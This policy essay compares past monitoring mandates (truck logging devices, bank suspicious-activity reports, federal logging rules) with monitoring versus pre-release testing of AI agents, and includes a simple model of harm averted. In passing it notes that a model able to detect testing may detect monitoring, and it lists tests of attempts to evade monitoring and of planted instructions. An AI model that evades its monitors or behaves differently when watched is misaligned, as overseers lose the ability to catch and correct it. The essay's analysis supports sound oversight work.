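US rules limit truck drivers' working hours because tired drivers may crash. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all drivers have had to record their hours on an electronic device, which is harder to falsify than a paper logbook. The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

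Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, compared small trucking companies with eight large ones that had installed electronic logging devices years earlier. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a bad winter, should have shown up in both groups. Their data covered about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

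The devices achieved their immediate aim of reducing violations of the hours rules. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MHL News article by the same researchers, reported that inspectors found intentional violations by independent drivers in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% once it began and 6.0% after penalties increased in April 2018. The final study reported a 43% fall in hours violations for companies with a single truck.

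But those companies also committed 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small companies did not fall compared with large ones, and may have risen.

Pay is a plausible explanation, because most long-distance drivers earn more if they cover more miles. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, and hid the hour over the legal limit of 11, now has to average about 65 miles an hour instead of 60 to cover the same distance within the limit. Criminologists call a shift from one offence to another "displacement".

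The evidence that crashes rose is weaker than the evidence that they did not fall. The study was not a randomized experiment, and it covers less than nine months under the mandate. Freight was also booming in 2018, which may have affected small companies differently, although the researchers tried to account for changes in shipping volumes.

Some trucking companies still tamper with their electronic logging devices. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that companies inspectors cited for tampering in May 2026 had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than others. This does not show that tampering causes crashes, since a company that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the regulator removed 133 devices from its approved list in November. A company can therefore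 buy a device in good faith and still have unreliable records.

A similar displacement could happen with AI agents. If the manufacturer's monitor keeps pausing the purchasing agent, the purchasing officer might start using an unregistered agent on her own laptop. The monitor would raise fewer alarms, and the company might conclude that its agents had become safer. To check whether they had, it would need a measure that doesn't come from the monitor, such as how much money it loses to false invoices.

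### Millions of reports from banks

US banks have to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency. Financial institutions filed about 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year.

As far as banks can tell, investigators follow up on only a small share of the suspicious activity reports that banks file. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 reports. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that rate applied to the whole group, about one alert in 600 would have led to contact from an investigator.

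That probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. A report that nobody reads when it is filed may help connect two suspects months later. The tax authority's criminal investigators have said that in nearly nine out of ten cases they recommend for prosecution, the main suspect appears in a report required by bank secrecy law. But these reports include routine ones about large cash transactions, and a suspect's appearance in a report doesn't show that it helped investigators catch him.

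Nobody has a good measure of how much money laundering banks prevent by reporting suspicious transactions. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seize less than 1% of laundered money. The estimate is old and very rough, and it doesn't measure how many criminals avoid banks because of the monitoring.

Banks have a strong incentive to report too many transactions. Suppose filing a report costs $100, and a bank expects a $1 million fine if it misses a crime. The bank then saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts shows that very high fines can make reports less useful, because the bank no longer distinguishes the worst cases from trivial ones. He suggests lower fines and a fee for each report.

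Banks have reason to fear penalties. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after leaving 92% of its transaction volume without automatic monitoring for six years. The penalty was for that gap in coverage, but a cautious compliance officer at another bank may conclude that filing more reports is safer.

In October 2025, US regulators tried to reduce the unnecessary work. They clarified that banks do not have to report customers just because their cash transactions are close to $10,000, the level above which a separate report is required. Banks also do not have to document every decision not to file. This should save some time, but banks can still face large penalties for missing a crime and almost none for sending a useless report.

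The regulator should discourage operators of AI agents from sending useless reports as well as from withholding important ones. A fee for each report might deter small operators from reporting at all. Requiring operators to rank their reports by seriousness, and telling them which ones proved useful, would probably work better. If an operator ranked everything as urgent, the regulator could inspect its monitor.

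### US agencies that missed their logging deadline

After attackers got into federal networks through SolarWinds' software, the White House budget office ordered agencies to keep much better logs. Its August 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, gave them one year to reach a basic level of logging, 18 months to reach an intermediate level and two years to reach an advanced level. Agencies had to keep most kinds of log searchable for 12 months, then in cheaper storage for another 18 months.

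The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies when the two years were up in August 2023. Three had reached the advanced level, three were at the basic level, and the other 17 were below basic. Agencies blamed a shortage of skilled staff and technical difficulties, among other things. They also had to pay to collect and store far more data than before.

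These figures measure whether agencies kept the required logs, not whether they suffered fewer break-ins. In June 2023, a log helped the State Department notice unusual access to its email and discover that Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's cloud service. The department was paying for a more detailed log than many customers had, and its staff had written their own rule to search it. The Commerce Department was also a victim but had not noticed.

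The warning let Microsoft shut the hackers out and alert other victims. But by then the hackers had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft later made more detailed logs available at no extra charge.

If large federal agencies could not meet a two-year deadline for better logs, many hospitals and manufacturers will struggle with a long list of requirements for AI agents. So the law should begin with the few log fields that investigators need most. It should also require vendors to include those records in the basic price, so that small operators don't have to pay extra to detect a theft.

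### Better records and less harm compared

| Mandate | What it measured | Who could tamper | What followed from a bad reading | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air monitoring every sixth day | Particles in outdoor air | Local governments and polluters, by timing emissions or switching off monitors | Stricter permits and possible loss of road money | Slightly less pollution, mainly on measured days |
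| China's automatic air monitors | Particles in cities' air | Local officials before automation, and perhaps station operators afterwards | Damage to officials' careers | Better public information, but no clear estimate of the effect on pollution |
| Gujarat's monitors under the old rules | Particles from chimneys | Plants, for example by letting a device go offline | Perhaps an inspection | None found |
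| Gujarat's monitors with the market | Particles from chimneys | Plants, though missing data cost them money | More permits to buy, or a fine | Emissions 20% to 30% lower than under the old rules |
| Laboratory tests of diesel cars | Exhaust during a test | The manufacturer | No approval for sale | Volkswagen's cars passed but far exceeded the limit on the road |
| Electronic logs in trucks | Drivers' hours | Drivers, trucking companies and device vendors | A penalty or an order to stop driving | No fall in small companies' crashes, and perhaps a rise |
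| Banks' suspicious-activity reports | Suspicious transactions | Banks, by monitoring too little or reporting too much | A report that an investigator may read | Unknown |
| Federal logging memorandum | Activity on agencies' networks | Intruders and administrators | An investigation, if staff notice | Unknown |

Gujarat's market is the only one of these mandates with strong evidence of a large reduction in harm. A bad reading there automatically cost a plant money, and the regulator measured almost exactly what it wanted to reduce. The truck devices measured driving hours, and long hours are only one cause of crashes.

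Harm from AI agents is harder to measure than smoke, because a regulator can add up kilograms of particles but has no common unit for a forged order, a leaked patient record and a cancelled scan. Charging operators for each harmful run they find would also discourage them from looking. The closest equivalent is probably to attach consequences to the results of tests that someone else runs, such as the planted quotes.

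### Planning to measure the effect on agents

Lawmakers can make a new rule much easier to evaluate by staggering when organizations must comply. The truck mandate applied to almost everyone on the same day, so researchers had to compare small companies with large ones. A law on agents could have half of the ordinary operators, chosen at random, start monitoring six months or a year before the rest. Regulators will probably need to phase in the duty anyway. Frontier laboratories, and hospitals whose agents can change prescriptions, should start at once because the possible harm is too serious to delay monitoring.

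The regulator would compare the two groups using information that both already produce in the same way, such as insurance claims, fraud reports to banks and patients' complaints. It should not compare incidents found by monitors, because the group that starts monitoring first would almost certainly find more. It should start collecting this information at least a year before the first group starts monitoring, to see whether the groups were already similar.

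A regulator comparing operators with and without monitoring would need many in each group. If 4% of operators suffer a serious loss from an agent each year and monitoring cuts that to 2%, the regulator would need about 1,140 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%, it would need about 11,700 in each group.

The comparison is harder when operators share a software vendor. If the vendor turns on monitoring for all its customers at once, those in the later group are monitored too. The regulator could assign whole vendors to one group or the other, but it would then need even more operators, because customers of the same vendor tend to have the same problems.

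Even a very large trial could not show whether monitoring prevents disasters that happen once in ten years. For such disasters, regulators will have to use planted tests and near misses to check whether a monitor would have given a warning in time.

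## Which tests a monitoring rule could replace

Lawmakers did not introduce any of these older mandates to replace a safety test, so the mandates' record cannot settle whether monitoring AI agents would make testing before release unnecessary. The answer depends on the harm. Anyone who wants to replace tests with monitoring relies on five premises:

1. Tests predict poorly how an agent will behave in use.
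2. Someone can observe what the agent does in use.
3. That person recognizes misbehaviour in time.
4. The organization acts on the warning.
5. The harm done before it acts is tolerable.

All five conditions have to hold for the same harm. They can hold for an agent that makes billing errors, but most of them fail when someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon.

### Where the argument breaks down

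Tests often predict behaviour poorly. NIST points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so even an exact repeat of a test may give a different result. But tests of ability are more reliable, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed, so the premise that tests predict poorly is weak for network intrusions and help with weapons.

Monitoring can work for a manufacturer that wants to know whether its agent pays invoices correctly, but it fails when the operator is a criminal, because criminals will not monitor themselves.

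Slow data leaks are the hardest misbehaviour to recognize in time, because an agent that sends one wrong attachment a day leaves ordinary-looking traces. Leaks can also be fast. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. That is a short detection delay, but long enough to copy a large database.

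TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organizations, and 9% of small companies, monitored the AI they had in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. A law requiring monitoring would raise these figures, but it could not guarantee that organizations would act on what they found, as OpenAI's decision to continue its test in June showed. An organization may also be slow to correct errors that benefit it. If an agent overcharges customers, the operator gains until the customers complain.

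Whether the remaining harm is tolerable depends largely on whether someone can undo it. For example, a company can refund an overcharge, but a hospital cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to a stranger.

### A simple model

Let 1 stand for all the harm that agents would do without safeguards, and suppose that testing before release averts a share p of it. Monitoring detects a problem with probability q after a delay of d, and someone then stops the agent at once. If the harm builds up evenly over a period T, a share d/T has already happened by that point. On average, monitoring averts

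m = q(1 − d/T)

and it averts nothing if d exceeds T.

Suppose billing errors would build up steadily over 100 days, and a monitor has an 80% chance of catching them after five days. Then m, the expected share of the harm that monitoring prevents, is 0.8 × (1 − 5/100) = 0.76. If an agent does all its damage in an hour and nobody notices for a day, m is zero, even if the monitor is certain to catch it eventually.

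If testing averts half the harm from billing errors (p = 0.5) and monitoring still averts 0.76 of the harm that tests miss, together they avert 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88 of the harm.

Monitoring alone does at least as well as testing alone if d is no more than T(1 − p/q). With these values of p and q, this limit is 37.5% of T, or about 37 days for the billing errors and 22 minutes for the one-hour attack.

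Monitoring that works as well as testing is not enough to justify dropping the tests, however. With both safeguards, 12% of the harm from billing errors remains, compared with 24% with monitoring alone. Doubling a small, refundable loss may be acceptable if the tests are expensive.

The model also assumes that someone acts on every alarm. If staff act on only half of them, m falls from 0.76 to 0.38, and monitoring alone does worse than testing alone.

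### Four harms compared

The figures in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the harms differ. Testing averts half of each harm, so all the variation comes from monitoring.

| Harm | Time over which it builds up (T) | Delay (d) | Chance of detection (q) | Averted by monitoring alone | Averted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing errors | 100 days | 5 days | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Slow data leak | 60 days | 20 days | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
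| Fast network intrusion | 1 hour | 1 day | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Help with a biological weapon | One afternoon | 1 day | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |

For billing errors, the model probably understates the value of monitoring, because the operator can also refund customers for mistakes made before the alarm.

The model may overstate how much harm monitoring would avert in the data leak. Harm from a leak does not always build up evenly, since the first file to get out could be the most sensitive. If half the harm happened at the start, monitoring would avert only 0.17 instead of 0.33.

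A monitor that has to wait for a person is too slow to stop a fast intrusion. If software could block the agent within a minute, monitoring would avert 0.8 × (1 − 1/60) = 0.79 of the harm, so an operator could protect itself fairly well against its own agent. Withholding permissions that the agent does not need would protect the operator better. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues from data-protection law that reviewing an AI system's decisions cannot be sufficient, and that organizations have to use technical means to restrict what the system can do. But neither monitoring nor withholding permissions restrains an attacker who runs the agent himself.

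Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might get what he needs in one afternoon, but other people could still stop him long before he could carry out an attack. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Both measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI, but an operator would not provide either one by monitoring its AI agents.

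If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor answers as the model writes them and block dangerous ones with almost no delay. But the developer still needs tests before release to find out which dangerous tasks the model can help with and whether the block works. Even if the block stopped 88% of dangerous help, the remaining risk of mass deaths would be far too high to justify dropping those tests.

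### When both safeguards miss the same thing

The combined figure of 0.88 holds only if monitoring works as well on the harms that tests miss as on those they catch. If monitoring instead averts 88% of the harm that tests would avert and 64% of the rest, its average is still 76%, but the total falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82. With the same average, the total could be as low as 0.76 if monitoring averted all the harm that tests would avert, in which case the tests would add nothing.

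Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. They examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many could fail under the same conditions. They did not examine testing or monitoring, so their results do not show how much those two overlap.

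Release testing and monitoring are likely to miss some of the same problems when AI models do both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been independent. If a developer uses similar models to grade its release tests and to read traces, both may overlook the same trick. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also be able to tell when it is being monitored.

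Tests and monitoring can also overlap less than chance would predict. Monitoring covers an operator's own tools and data, which release tests leave out, so it may be especially good at catching what the tests missed. The total could then exceed 0.88.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that, when it comes to layered defences, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A regulator could measure the value of monitoring by having auditors collect cases that got past a developer's release tests and plant them where operators' monitors should catch them. The share caught would show directly how much monitoring adds to release testing.

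### Tests to drop, repeat or keep

| Decision | Tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drop where the operator monitors well | One-off accuracy scores for reversible tasks, and separate trials of every harmless setting | Real use gives better evidence, and someone can correct the mistakes |
| Repeat in use | Forged quotes and other planted instructions, reliability over long runs, and tests of the monitor | The results change with the model, tools and data |
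| Keep before release | Dangerous biological and cyber abilities, resistance to misuse, and attempts to evade monitoring | The harm may be too fast, too well hidden or too severe |

A one-off accuracy score is often the easiest test to give up. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the relevant technical standard for the EU AI Act describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum that a system must meet before it goes on sale. A developer could therefore report a score that has no effect on whether the system can be sold. Once a purchasing agent is in use, its operator can learn more from how often staff have to correct its orders.

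Lawmakers should look for savings first in tests that each operator has to repeat, not in those that a developer runs once for everyone. Suppose billing errors would cost a manufacturer £10,000 a year without safeguards. In the model, adding testing to monitoring averts another 12% of that, or £1,200. If testing its own setup cost £5,000 a year, the manufacturer could reasonably skip the test. But a developer's test that protected 1,000 such customers equally well would avert £1.2 million a year.

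An operator should be able to drop a test only while its agent's actions are reversible and its monitor does well on planted cases. The exemption should end if, for example, the agent gains permission to pay new suppliers.

Repeated tests suit anything that depends on an agent's surroundings. Mirto and colleagues explain that classical software testing assumes stable operating conditions, which agents often lack, but they still consider such testing necessary. The need to repeat tests will grow if models start to learn while they work. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that today's evaluations generally assume the developer has frozen the model before testing it. According to Lawfare, a model that keeps training could acquire a new ability or return to behaviour that its developer had removed.

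The operator needs to prepare for these tests before the agent starts work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends setting up trace recording in advance and documenting the critical failures most likely in the operator's field. A hospital, for example, would then know from the first day to look for appointments moved to the wrong patient.

Keeping pre-release tests is most important for models that people can download. Two members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous AI systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Even with that power, the department could not recall every copy of a downloaded model.

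*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a company can also move gradually from experimenting with a model internally to relying on it, without a single moment that counts as deployment. Models used internally therefore need the development-stage tests discussed earlier, including one before they first get access to live systems.

### The case for regulating use

Those who oppose mandatory testing usually want to regulate harmful use instead of development. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but does not dictate how to make hammers. He adds that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while startups cannot. Perault works for the investment firm a16z, which funds technology startups and so has a financial interest in lighter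 rules.

His argument works well for billing errors, where the victim can identify the company and recover the money, but poorly for a biological attack, because punishing the attacker would not undo the deaths. The point about costs also applies to monitoring, since a startup that runs agents would have to pay for it every day, whereas a developer's tests would cost the startup nothing directly. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists protection against catastrophic cyber and national-security risks separately from punishing harmful use, which suggests the firm does not expect punishment alone to be enough.

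Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting a model's release delays wide access to its abilities by only a few months, because other developers soon match them and publish models that anyone can download. To prevent this, governments would need ever tighter control over research and publication. They would rather invest in defences that work against any attacker, such as security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids.

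They accept, however, that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders more time. A hospital can use that time to repair its systems only if someone has found out what the new model can do. They therefore argue mainly against letting government block a release, and much less against testing. Neither they nor Perault proposes that operators' monitoring should replace testing for dangerous abilities.

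### The case for testing first

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the strictest approach. Their 2025 bill would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy and ban the release of an advanced model until it met the bill's safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Senator Mark Warner has also introduced a bill that would require government testing of the most advanced models (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). He compares such tests to safety standards for drugs and cars (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser in the Trump administration, called for an approach like the one used for new drugs (Lawfare).

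The best argument for testing before release is that it can prevent harm that nobody could stop in time. It also protects people without relying on thousands of operators to read their alarms. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports mandatory evaluation but calls for developers to disclose information before they start training a model or use it internally. The institute is mainly concerned about an AI system far more capable than people, which it believes could threaten everyone before its release.

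The comparison with drugs is limited because an approved drug stays much closer to what regulators tested than an agent does. An agent can change when a hospital gives it a new login. Testing before release also depends on a capable regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would be limited by CAISI's staff and tools.

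### The case for both

NIST says that testing before release is valuable but that monitoring has to complement it. Its best reason is that each can improve the other, because problems found in use can become new test cases. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a national system for reporting harmful events involving AI, because many risks become apparent only after release. Daniel Ho, a co-author, has said that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (2025).

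US policy is moving in this direction. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering assessment before and after release, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Licensed outside organizations would assess the largest developers, including how they monitor risks. But the bill focuses on developers, so it would not require a manufacturer to monitor an AI agent it uses for purchasing.

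Requiring both testing and monitoring for every agent would waste money, since some agents, such as one that drafts a canteen menu, may need neither. The case for requiring both is strongest where they catch different problems, such as a dangerous ability that testers can find and a faulty permission that only the operator can see.

### Cost and delay

| Approach | Main cost | Delay to release |
|---|---|---|
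| Monitoring instead of testing | Every covered operator pays continuously | None |
| Approval before release | Developers and government pay for each model | Days or weeks, and longer if a model fails |
| Both, with only dangerous-ability tests before release | Both kinds of cost, but fewer tests | Days or weeks for the most capable models, none for others |

Monitoring may cost more in total than testing because so many organizations have to do it. In the earlier example, tiered review of 100,000 runs a day cost about $1.2 million a year. Nine such operators would together spend more than the 2024 budget of CAISI's predecessor, which Gailmard and colleagues put at $10 million. That budget was too small for the agency's task, and developers also pay for their own tests, but dropping government tests would still save little compared with the cost of monitoring.

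Better engineering can make monitoring much cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used tiering to cut the extra computing needed for one kind of real-time check from 23% to about 1%. For an operator that spends $10,000 a day running models, this would reduce the added cost from $2,300 to about $100.

The main drawback of testing is probably delay. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra caused very little delay, but the federal arrangement allows up to 30 days. If a model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day wait uses up about a sixth of that lead, although rivals under the same rule would have to wait too. Voluntary testing, which Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball have proposed and discussed with Rozenshtein (2026), would cause less friction, but a developer with something to hide could decline.

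Lawmakers can limit the delay from pre-release testing by letting only the tests for dangerous abilities and misuse hold up a release, and by setting a deadline for the testers. If the testers miss it, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers could release it with high-risk uses blocked until the results arrive. A developer that wants to publish the weights should have to wait for them.
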